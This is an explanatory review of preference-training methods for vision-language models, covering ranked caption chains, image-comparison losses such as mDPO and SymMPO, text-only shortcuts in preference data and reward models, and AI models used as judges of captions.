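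The three methods differ in how they treat a mistake in ranking the worse captions. Suppose a model scores the captions 3, 0, 1 and 2, ranking the caption with three errors above the caption with one.

| Method | Probability with scores 3, 2, 1, 0 | Probability with scores 3, 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO, captions 1 and 2 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Multi-preference optimization | 0.644 | 0.644 |
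| Ranking | 0.313 | 0.016 |

Training raises these probabilities, so only the ranking loss penalizes the wrong order. Multi-preference optimization gives both sets of scores the same loss, and pairwise DPO gives the wrong set a lower loss because that set has a larger gap between captions 1 and 2. Gupta and colleagues avoided rankings partly because reliable ones are expensive to collect, but the order of a degraded chain is already known from how it was made.

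### Small margins on two models

Blume and colleagues trained PerceptionLM (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) on chains from two video collections, MSR-VTT and PE-Video. They compared the ranking loss with pairwise DPO, multi-preference optimization and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the good caption without using the rejected ones. Claude compared each model's captions with reference captions and scored them from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for relevance, which measures whether a caption's statements are accurate.

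| Training | PerceptionLM, MSR-VTT | PerceptionLM, PE-Video | Qwen2.5-VL, MSR-VTT | Qwen2.5-VL, PE-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.29 | 6.72 | 6.73 | 6.74 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.44 | 6.35 | 7.13 | 7.31 |
| Pairwise DPO | 7.29 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 7.33 |
| Multi-preference optimization | 7.31 | 7.57 | 7.11 | 7.35 |
| Ranking | 7.38 | 7.67 | 7.21 | 7.46 |

For PerceptionLM, most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning comes from having any rejected caption. Pairwise DPO scores 0.85 and 1.22 points higher, and ranking adds only about 0.1 more. For Qwen2.5-VL, pairwise DPO is no better than supervised fine-tuning, but ranking is clearly better.

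Ranking and multi-preference optimization both use every caption in the chain, so the gap between their scores, 0.07 to 0.11 points, is the best measure of what the order of the captions adds. Ranking also came first or tied for first on the other three qualities that Claude scored (descriptiveness, the order of events and fluency). This is encouraging, but all four scores come from the same captions, and the tables have no error bars.

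The advantage mostly shrinks or disappears on other tests. On VDC, a benchmark that tests whether a caption contains enough information to answer questions about the video, PerceptionLM was 44.5 percent accurate with ranking and 43.8 percent with multi-preference optimization. Qwen2.5-VL did slightly worse with ranking, at 45.3 percent compared with 45.5 percent. On about 2,000 multiple-choice questions with paragraph-length answers, PerceptionLM did equally well with ranking and pairwise DPO, while Qwen2.5-VL answered about 12 more questions correctly with ranking.

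The paper doesn't report results for ordinary DPO trained on all the pairs in each chain, which would use the order without the Plackett-Luce formula. The closest test used RankNet, a pairwise loss similar to DPO without a reference model. Under a stricter judge, RankNet scored 4.91 for relevance and Plackett-Luce scored 5.27. The missing reference model might explain the difference, so the benefit of ranked chains could come from the extra comparisons rather than the formula.

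### A hundred videos per comparison

People also compared captions from different versions of PerceptionLM, using 100 videos for each comparison. In two comparisons, every version had trained on caption chains. In the other two, the ranking model had trained on chains and the baselines on captions with separately inserted errors. The last column gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if people had no preference, assuming one independent judgment per video.

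| Ranking compared with | Baseline's training data | Ranking preferred | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-preference optimization | Caption chains | 53% | 62% |
| Pairwise DPO | Caption chains | 56% | 27% |
| Multi-preference optimization | Separate errors | 60% | 5.7% |
| Pairwise DPO | Separate errors | 61% | 3.5% |

The first two results isolate the ranking loss, but neither can be distinguished from chance. If people preferred the ranking model's captions to those from multi-preference optimization 53 percent of the time, a study would need about 2,200 videos to have a good chance of detecting it. The other two results are stronger, although one result at 3.5 percent is weak evidence when there are four tests. They also come from comparisons that change the data and the loss together, so they support the whole method more than the ranking loss.

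### Training the vision encoder

Many projects freeze the vision encoder during preference training and train only the language model. Blume and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on PE-Video both with the encoder frozen and with it trained.

| Training | Relevance, encoder frozen | Relevance, encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.31 | 7.34 |
| Pairwise DPO | 7.33 | 7.35 |
| Ranking | 7.34 | 7.46 |

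With a frozen encoder, ranking has almost no advantage over the other methods. A likely reason is that the encoder's output can lack the details that distinguish captions in a chain. If two captions differ only in the colour of a jacket and the output barely distinguishes red from green, the language model has little to base the ranking on, however it is trained. Training the encoder lets the loss change which visual details reach the language model. However, the evidence comes from one model on one dataset, and the gain is 0.12 points.

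Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that preference training can improve an encoder in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. They trained models on the same 20,000 examples with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning, then tested the encoders without the language model. In one setup, a simple classifier using the encoder's output recognized objects in photographs 1.83 percentage points more accurately after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning.

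They also froze the trained encoders and attached them to a new language model. With one encoder, the average score on visual question benchmarks was 52.4 for the original version, 54.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 55.6 after DPO. Since the language model was new, the gain had to come from the encoder, but most of it came from the training that the fine-tuned and DPO versions shared. Song and colleagues acknowledge that DPO had the advantage of seeing rejected answers.

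The two studies disagree on whether ordinary pairs are enough to improve the encoder. In the caption study, training the encoder barely helped pairwise DPO, whereas in the other study DPO clearly improved encoders. The captions in each pair differed by only one inserted error, and more varied pairs may give the encoder more to learn from.

### Inserted errors and real ones

Training on a chain teaches a model to avoid the errors that Claude inserts, which may not be the errors the model makes. A captioning model might never confuse red and green jackets but often invent a second person in the background. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that training on inserted errors therefore does little to reduce a model's own hallucinations.

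They also argue that DPO struggles to teach answers that the model would almost never write. Suppose training makes such an answer ten billion times more probable while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. With β at 0.3, the DPO loss falls to about 0.001 and learning almost stops, even though the answer may still be too improbable for the model to produce. They therefore fine-tune the model on corrected answers first, so that these answers are more probable when DPO starts.

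Blume and colleagues tested their chains against three methods that build pairs from the model's own captions. PerceptionLM scored 5.27 for relevance with chains and 5.13 with the best of the other three methods. The result suggests that inserted errors can still be useful. Training also applies a small language-modelling loss to the good caption, which makes that kind of caption more probable and may explain part of the result.

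A reward model trained on one kind of pair can fail on others. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several preference datasets and tested each one on pairs from all of them. One of the datasets, POVID, pairs correct answers with versions that contain inserted errors. The reward model trained on it chose correctly in 99.5 percent of POVID's own test pairs, but averaged only 47 percent on the other five datasets, slightly worse than guessing. On the human corrections from RLHF-V, it preferred the uncorrected answer in 69 percent of pairs.

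Ye and colleagues blame hidden patterns in the artificial data. Training on RLHF-V's human corrections led to a similar problem, with 94.7 percent accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset but an average of 55 percent on the others. Caption chains could contain such patterns too, because an inserted detail may fit awkwardly with the surrounding words. But if the models had relied mainly on awkward wording, training the vision encoder should have made little difference.

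### Claude as author and judge

Claude wrote the good captions, inserted the errors and scored the results. It also wrote the reference captions used for scoring, so a model could gain points by writing like Claude without describing the video more accurately. All the trained models learned from Claude's captions, so this casts more doubt on their large lead over the original models than on the small differences among the trained models.

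As a check, Blume and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It gave lower scores but also scored ranking highest for relevance in all four combinations of model and dataset. On MSR-VTT, PerceptionLM scored 4.54 with ranking and 4.45 with either pairwise DPO or multi-preference optimization. The two judges' relevance scores correlated at 0.72. But GPT-OSS used the same reference captions, so the check can't rule out an advantage for models that write like Claude.

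Automatic scores also follow human judgment only roughly. When Ye and colleagues had people rate 500 detailed captions, an existing method that scores captions with GPT-4 had a 0.40 correlation with the human ratings. Their own method, which splits a caption into separate claims and checks each one, reached 0.66. With errors of that size, a gap of 0.1 between two average scores could easily come from a slight bias in the judge model's scoring.

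### Rankings made by people

Human rankings cover the kinds of errors and trade-offs that occur in real captions. In *Filter & Align*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2023) collected such rankings for COCO-HF, a dataset of 1,000 photographs with 8 to 10 captions each. The captions came from an existing human-written dataset, captioning models and annotators. Trained annotators then compared two captions at a time on accuracy, completeness, vividness and context (background and atmosphere).

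The researchers turned these judgments into a ranking of the captions for each photograph. One of these captions can be better than another in some ways and worse in others, unlike the captions in a degraded chain. For example, a short caption may be entirely correct while a longer one describes much more but gets a colour wrong, and a single ranking has to place one above the other.

They then split each ranking back into pairs, up to 45 for ten captions, and trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots from ranked behaviour, points out that this keeps the data but loses the joint structure of the ranking.

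The reward model scored 128 million image-caption pairs, mostly from the web, and the 15 million with the highest scores were kept as training data. A captioning model trained on this selection scored 68.3 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, compared with 46.7 for a model trained on all the pairs. Selecting the same number of pairs with an existing image-text similarity score gave 55.4.

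This success is a little surprising, because the annotators only compared captions of the same photograph, while the filter compares scores across millions of different images. The study of caption ratings had left open whether scores could be compared this way, but they were evidently comparable enough for a rough selection. The captions with the highest scores were also much longer than those the similarity scores selected, as expected when annotators reward completeness and vivid detail.

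## Preference training that ignores the image

The caption filter in *Filter & Align* favoured long captions. Length is one example of a text-only shortcut, a pattern in the text that lets a model predict the preferred response without using the image. If most pairs in a dataset contain such a pattern, the pairwise loss can fall a long way while the model learns nothing about images.

### A preference that the wording gives away

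Suppose a photograph shows a woman with an umbrella, and a rater compares two answers to the question of what she is carrying:

- Chosen: She has something in her hand, possibly an umbrella.
- Rejected: She is carrying a walking stick.

Someone could guess this choice without seeing the photograph, because the first answer is more cautious and so less likely to be wrong. Umbrellas and walking sticks may appear in only a few other pairs, but cautious phrases can appear in thousands of chosen answers. Training then makes the model write "possibly" more often, whether or not it can tell an umbrella from a walking stick.

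Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the model's preference between two answers into a text part and an image part:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi(y_l \mid x, m)} = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \left[\ell(m, y_w) - \ell(m, y_l)\right]$$

Here m is the image, x the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The first term on the right is the preference the model would have without the image. The quantity ℓ(m, y) is the logarithm of the factor by which the image multiplies the probability of answer y, so the bracket measures how much the image shifts the preference towards the chosen answer.

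The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the text part and the image part. With β at 0.1, raising either part by 5 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47. Once the text part has risen by 30, DPO's updates for that pair shrink to about a tenth of their initial size, so a model that has learned the shortcut learns little more from that pair about the difference between the objects.

The resulting model may still do well on a hallucination test, at least under rules like those of Mickus and colleagues, which don't count expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations. The labels can also cause the problem if a judge model overlooked the visual evidence when choosing between the answers.

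### The same training without images

*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much DPO learns from the images in preference data. The researchers trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset of AI feedback on answers from 12 vision-language models. They then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the 96-question hallucination test, the version trained without images did about as well as the version trained with them, or slightly better.

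However, ordinary DPO had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little gain to lose by removing the images. The control is better evidence that this training used its images poorly than that images never matter in DPO. Two other results support this interpretation. Ordinary DPO did not improve with more pairs, and it lowered the score of another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2.19 to 2.14.

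The control also removed images only from training, so both versions of Bunny still received them during the test. A model can depend on an image to answer a question even if its latest round of training taught it nothing about images.

### Changing the image and anchoring the reward

Wang and colleagues add two terms to the DPO loss and call the result mDPO. The first term compares images instead of answers. It keeps the chosen answer fixed and pairs the original image, $m_w$, with a less suitable one, $m_l$:

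$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, x)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the answer becomes more probable with the original image than with the rejected one. The wording is the same on both sides, so the text part cancels and only the difference between ℓ($m_w$, $y_w$) and ℓ($m_l$, $y_w$) remains. A general preference for "possibly" therefore no longer lowers the loss. The rejected image is a random crop of less than 20 percent of the original, and the method assumes that the answer fits it less well, without anyone judging the pair.

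The second term is an anchor on the reward of the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, x)} - \delta\right)$$

With δ at its default of 0, the term pushes the reward above zero, so that the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the reference model does. Ordinary DPO doesn't require this, because its loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

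Suppose training quadruples that ratio. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The anchor loss falls from 0.69 to 0.66 if the chosen answer's probability has doubled, but rises to 0.73 if it has halved. The combined loss therefore favours making the chosen answer more likely.

The anchor adds an absolute element to a relative method, because it scores the chosen answer without comparing it to a rejected one. But the score is measured against the probability the reference model gives that answer, not against a standard of accuracy. If the chosen answer contains a hallucination, the anchor makes that hallucination more likely too.

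The table shows what each term contributed for Bunny. Its last column comes from Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
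| All three terms (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison helps more than the anchor. Together they add 0.68 points to ordinary DPO, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. This may be because the image comparison is relative, so without the anchor, a model can satisfy it by making the answer slightly less likely with the original image and much less likely with the cropped one.

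About half of the 0.68-point gain comes from the 12 questions that contain a false claim about the image. On these, the average score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. Rejecting a false claim requires looking at the picture, so this pattern fits the theory, but 12 questions are a small sample. When experts compared the two models' answers on MMHal-Bench, they preferred DPO in 11 percent of cases and judged mDPO better or equal in the rest.

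mDPO may reduce hallucinations partly because the model's descriptions mention fewer objects. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, Bunny's descriptions mentioned 74.1 percent of the annotated objects after DPO and 67.4 percent after mDPO. Wang and colleagues call the decrease minor.

### A constant that no longer cancels

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical gap in the image comparison. The β log Z term in DPO's reward cancels only when both rewards are for the same input, which includes the image. With two different images, the reward difference still contains β log Z($m_w$, x) − β log Z($m_l$, x), which mDPO's loss leaves out.

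Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by going back to comparing answers, but they use two images. They pair each image with the most similar one in the dataset and produce a good answer to the same question for each. When the model is given one of the images, it should prefer the answer produced for that image. Each comparison uses only one image, so the constants cancel.

The symmetry also blocks text-only shortcuts, because each answer is chosen once and rejected once. A model that ignores the images can get the total of the two losses no lower than 1.39, and only by having no preference between the answers. If it prefers one answer by a scaled margin of 1, the total rises to 1.63. The method relies on the two answers fitting different images. If both photographs show a dog on a sofa and both answers mention only the dog, the labels are arbitrary.

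The full method, SymMPO, adds an anchor and a term that keeps the two preferences about equally strong. It also keeps the ordinary DPO loss, which still allows shortcuts. To make the ordinary pairs, Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the claims in a response by whether they agreed with a detailed machine-written caption. The language model then wrote one answer from the claims that agreed and another from those that didn't. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on data from the same 21,400 prompts.

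| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination | Descriptions with an absent object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.26 | 56.2% | 56.5% | 71.8% |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.44 | 49.0% | 12.9% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 2.71 | 50.0% | 19.9% | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 2.89 | 42.7% | 19.5% | 82.6% |

The advantage of mDPO over ordinary DPO is less consistent here than in the original paper. mDPO did better on AMBER's factual questions and on the overall MMHal-Bench score, but its hallucination rate was no lower, and it mentioned absent objects in more of its descriptions. The 13-billion-parameter model also described images more accurately after ordinary DPO than after mDPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that their machine-written captions were unreliable about fine details, but ordinary DPO learned from the same captions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

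The anchor mattered about as much as the symmetric pairs. Without it, SymMPO's score on MMHal-Bench fell to 2.39 and its hallucination rate rose to 59.4 percent. Without the symmetric pairs, the figures were 2.53 and 50.0 percent.

Another way to make the comparison depend on the image is to show the model a distorted version and use its answer as the rejected one. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this, then runs ordinary DPO with the original image. With about 8,000 such pairs and no human or AI judge, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 30.5 to 37.2 on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability. Both answers come from the same model, so they should differ less in style than answers from different sources.

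### Reward models that read only the text

A reward model can take the same shortcut, and its accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset may hide the problem. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three datasets: VLFeedback, which contains GPT-4V's judgments of model answers; POVID, with its inserted errors; and RLHF-V, with its human corrections. They removed the images during training, testing or both, then measured how often each model preferred the chosen answer.

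| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

A model given no images was only 1.2 percentage points less accurate on average. Some of its accuracy on VLFeedback is legitimate, because an answer can be better for reasons that show in the text, such as clarity. *BaseReward* (2025) also reports that adding text-only preference data helps reward models for images and text. But the answers in each POVID or RLHF-V pair are supposed to differ in whether they match the image, so these pairs should be much harder for a text-only model.

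Answer length explains little of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8 percent of RLHF-V pairs and 31.5 percent of POVID pairs, but text-only models stayed accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths. In POVID, the inserted errors often add details that the question didn't ask about, and a model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant details.

These patterns differ between datasets, so the reward models, like those in *Painting with Words*, did much worse on pairs from a dataset they had not trained on. Average accuracy fell from 91.4 to 68.1 percent. The model trained on POVID chose correctly in all of POVID's test pairs but in only 47.8 percent of RLHF-V's. Training on 79,000 questions from VLFeedback instead of 3,000 barely changed accuracy on the other datasets.

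To connect these failures to the shortcuts, Li and colleagues divided the unfamiliar test pairs by whether a text-only model got them right. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got right. This gap probably overstates the reliance on shortcuts, because similar models tend to fail together on pairs that are hard or wrongly labelled.

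Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one and uses it to weight the pairs:

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

The training procedure multiplies the main model's loss on each pair, $\mathcal{L}$, by this weight. Suppose the main model has a loss of 0.7 on each of two pairs. If the text-only model has a loss of 0.1 on the first pair, it can predict the preferred response from the wording, and the weight is 0.125. If its loss on the second is 1.4, the weight is 0.667, so that pair counts over five times as much. A wrong label can also give the text-only model a high loss, so the method needs fairly clean labels. The text-only model is needed only during training.

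The reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 percent and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. A developer who tested only on familiar datasets would therefore have chosen the model trained without reweighting, despite its much lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o judged the results. On MM-Vet, the model scored 43.4 without selection. Selecting with an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while reweighting brought it to 44.5. The reweighted models did better in all nine combinations of dataset and test, though some of the gains were small.

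### Insensitivity across images and within an image

A trained model may respond too little to an image even when the data contains no obvious shortcut. Feng and colleagues distinguish two forms of this problem. Insensitivity across images means that the model's preference between two answers barely changes when the image does. It might prefer "umbrella" to "walking stick" by the same margin for the original photograph and for a copy with the umbrella covered. Insensitivity within an image means that the correct image doesn't favour the right answer over the wrong one. The photograph makes "umbrella" and "walking stick" more likely to the same degree, so the model chooses between them based on the wording or general knowledge.

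They also link the two by proving that if the damaged image adds nothing to either answer, and the preference is the same for both images, then the original image adds nothing to the preference either. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so it clarifies the terms more than it explains why models fail.

Their method, PEA-DPO, also combines answer comparisons with image comparisons, but chooses the rejected image more carefully. It makes 30 versions of the image, each with a random 9 percent covered, and keeps the one that CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, scores as least similar to the original. This tends to remove something important to the scene. But the choice doesn't depend on the question, so the method might cover the woman's face and leave the umbrella visible.

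The version Feng and colleagues tested drops the reference model and uses fixed margins:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\, 1.5 - [h(m_w, y_w) - h(m_w, y_l)]\right) + 0.2\,\max\left(0,\, 4.5 - [h(m_w, y_w) - h(m_l, y_w)]\right)$$

Here h is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. The first term addresses insensitivity within an image, and the second addresses insensitivity across images. A margin of 4.5 is very demanding because the average token must be about 90 times as probable with the original image as with the masked one. Words such as "the" are easy to predict with either image, so few answers can reach this margin, and the second term probably keeps affecting the model's updates throughout training.

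A larger vision-language model judged the 22,000 preference pairs used for training. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 2.11 to 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, and the share of its descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 53.6 to 4.3 percent. The share of present objects it mentioned on AMBER also fell, from 51.0 to 46.7 percent. GPT-4V scored higher on MMHal-Bench, at 3.49, and mentioned 67.1 percent of the objects present, although the paper reports that its models significantly outperform GPT-4V.

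Most of the gain came from the ordinary answer comparisons. The table combines two of the paper's experiments to show what different rejected images added. (The first row's score is 3.02 in the paper's main results.)

| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, chosen with CLIP | 3.03 | 36% |
| Completely black | 2.90 | 41% |
| None (answer comparisons only) | 2.81 | 38% |
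| Random crop | 2.69 | 42% |
| Random blocks masked | 2.64 | 42% |
| Rotated | 2.47 | 46% |

The model did worse with a random crop than with no image comparison, although cropping had worked best for mDPO. A rotated photograph of an umbrella still shows an umbrella, so training the model to assign the correct answer a lower probability for the rotated image teaches it something false. The CLIP-selected images helped, but the difference in hallucination rates between the first and third rows is only about two answers out of 96.

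### Whether absolute labels avoid the fault

Models can also learn text-only shortcuts from absolute scores. If raters give cautious answers high scores, a model trained on those scores can learn to reward caution as easily as one trained on pairs. Correct/incorrect labels on short answers prevent this shortcut, because an automatic check ignores phrasing. But the model may still be able to work out or guess the answer from the question alone.

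Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, ran a no-image control with this kind of label. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL models on geometry problems, rewarding correct answers and the right format, and in one condition replaced every training image with a gray rectangle. They tested all the models with real images. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training with images raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, from 17.5 percent, and training with gray rectangles raised it by 12.5 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray rectangles produced 78 percent of the gain from training with images.

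About half of the smaller model's gain remained on questions where the original model already gave a readable answer, so the models had not simply learned to put their answers in the expected format. When the researchers removed the test images, almost all the improvement disappeared for every version. A drop in score without images therefore doesn't show that training taught the model to see.

Longer training with real images could even make perception worse. After 400 steps, geometry scores had risen to 43.6 and 45.3 percent in two runs of the smaller model. But on pairs of coordinate plots where the model had to find a named point, the share of pairs with both answers right fell from 45.5 to about 41 percent.

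Ye and colleagues then kept the reward and changed the data. They generated plots with labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They paired each plot with another that had the same question, and in many pairs the answers differed. A model that always gives the same answer to a question can't be right on both plots in such a pair, much as a text-only preference can't satisfy both halves of SymMPO's symmetric pairs.

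On plots more crowded than any in training, the larger model's accuracy rose from 42.5 to 74.0 percent after 30 training steps and to 87.5 percent after 100. Training with gray rectangles for 30 steps produced essentially no gain. In another condition, the model saw the real plots with captions it could read the answers from. It earned almost full reward in training, but its accuracy improved by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 without the captions.

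These results suggest that the data is the main cause. The same correct/incorrect reward taught the model to use images when the answer depended on them, but did so much less when the text was enough. Coordinate plots are far simpler than photographs, but they don't have to replace ordinary data entirely. When plots made up a third of the training data, the model achieved over 80 percent of the gain it got from plots alone.

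The label format may still affect how many shortcuts a model can learn, because the two texts in a preference pair can differ in style as well as accuracy. None of these experiments removed the images and then trained on both ratings and comparisons of the same answers, so the size of this extra risk is unknown.

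## AI models as judges of captions and visual answers

A program that can check the x-coordinate of a point on a plot can't check whether a caption describes a street scene well. Developers who want to train on captions or long answers therefore often use a judge model, which rates, compares or ranks the outputs of other models.

A judge model can produce preferences in several ways. It can look at two answers together and pick one. It can score each answer, and the higher-scoring one is marked as chosen. Or it can check the claims in each answer one at a time, and the answer with fewer false claims wins. Only the first method is a relative judgment, since in the other two a program turns absolute judgments into comparisons. Several well-known AI preference datasets consist almost entirely of these converted judgments.

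### Ratings turned into pairs

In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 82,400 instructions about images from a pool of 12 models, with at least four answers per instruction. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model from 2023, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The researchers averaged the three ratings, marked the answer with the higher average in each pair as chosen, and dropped ties, which left 399,400 pairs. Four answers per instruction would make about 494,000 pairs, so roughly a fifth seem to have tied.

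Averaging the ratings can hide how two answers differ on a single criterion. Suppose one answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another gets 3, 4 and 5. The first averages 4.33 and the second 4.0, so training favours the first even though it is less faithful to the image. The ratings also aren't fully independent, because the researchers saved money by putting all four answers into one prompt, so GPT-4V could see the others while it rated each one.

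GPT-4V's ratings cost about 0.4 cents per instruction, while one human comparison for LLaVA-RLHF cost 30 cents. On 200 random pairs, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76 percent of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs with DPO and named the result Silkie. In the mDPO paper, "Silkie" refers to the training data instead. The table compares Silkie with simpler ways to use the same answers. MME tests visual perception with short questions.

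| Training added to Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| DPO, longest answer chosen | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer chosen | 1210.0 | 45.9 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 49.9 |
| Imitating GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 50.7 |

Silkie did better than the original model on every general benchmark, and its hallucination score improved from 2.89 to 3.02. Training the model to prefer longer answers, or to prefer GPT-4V's own answers, lowered the perception score, so the ratings evidently captured more than either preference. But a model trained to imitate GPT-4V's answers, without any rejected ones, beat Silkie on both measures in the table. The stronger evidence for the ratings comes from two tests of mathematical and academic reasoning, where imitation lowered the scores and training on the ratings raised them.

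Silkie also needed a lot of data. When it was trained on a fifth of the instructions, about 16,000, its MM-Vet score was 45.1, no better than before training.

In a smaller test, Li and colleagues compared training on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback with training on the 1,400 human corrections from RLHF-V. The AI preferences improved general perception more, while the human corrections reduced hallucinations but hurt other abilities. This is weak evidence about whether humans or AI models judge better, because RLHF-V's annotators only corrected hallucinations, while GPT-4V rated answers to all kinds of questions.

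### Scores for satellite captions

ScoreRS, a pointwise reward model for satellite and aerial images, learned partly from pairs of captions. In *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three models captioned each image, and GPT-4o scored the captions on five qualities such as accuracy and conciseness. The caption with the highest average score was then paired, as the preferred one, with each of the other two. Human experts agreed with the preference in 92.6 percent of 1,000 such pairs. Agreement was much lower for VLFeedback, at 76 percent, perhaps because the two weaker captions in ScoreRS's data are never compared with each other.

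The researchers did not need a judge for questions with a definite answer. If a small model's answer differed from the one in the dataset, they used the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's as rejected. But Muhtar and colleagues also show that existing remote-sensing datasets contain false answers, and a pair with a false answer as chosen trains the reward model to prefer the mistake.

CLIP's average classification accuracy was 57.6 percent before training, 63.5 percent after training on all the data, and 71.0 percent after training on only the 30 percent with the highest ScoreRS scores. Selecting 30 percent with CLIP's own similarity score gave 70.0 percent, so most of the benefit came from discarding data, and the learned preferences added one percentage point.

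ScoreRS can also provide a reward for GRPO. If a new answer scores higher than a reference answer to the same question by a gap of g, its reward is

$$r = 1 - e^{-\beta g}$$

and otherwise its reward is zero. With β at 1, a lead of 0.5 earns 0.39 and a lead of 2 earns 0.86. The reference answer works as an anchor, since a group of answers that are all worse than it earns nothing. The anchor is only as good as the reference, which usually comes from an existing instruction dataset.

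### Checking one claim at a time

Rating a long answer as a whole is hard for a judge model for the same reason it is hard for a person. In *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model instead divides the answer into separate claims, such as that a clock shows about 11:20, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. A vision-language model then uses the image to answer each question. A claim is rejected if "no" is more probable than "yes", and the answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.

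A zero on this score means that no errors were detected in the answer, whereas Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero. Converting the scores into pairs loses this information, because a pair of answers with four and five errors is then treated the same as a pair with zero and one.

Counting errors also favours short answers. An answer with ten claims, two false (−2), ranks below an answer with three claims, one false (−1). Yu and colleagues therefore dropped pairs in which the chosen answer was too short, until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word.

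They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same amount of data with different labels.

| Labels | People agree with the pair | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 54.5% |
| Whole-answer scores, 34-billion-parameter judge | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| VLFeedback (GPT-4V's ratings) | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| Claim checks, 12-billion-parameter judge | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Claim checks, 34-billion-parameter judge | 96.7% | 20.6% |

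The same judge that was nearly useless when scoring whole answers was very effective when checking claims. The comparison with VLFeedback is harder to interpret because its answers come from many models, while RLAIF-V samples both answers in a pair from the model it is training.

VLFeedback's agreement with human judgement is 92.3 percent in Yu and colleagues' evaluation but 76 percent in its own paper, partly because Yu and colleagues also count ties as correct. Three of the four agreement figures are exact multiples of one thirtieth, so the samples may have been as small as 30 pairs.

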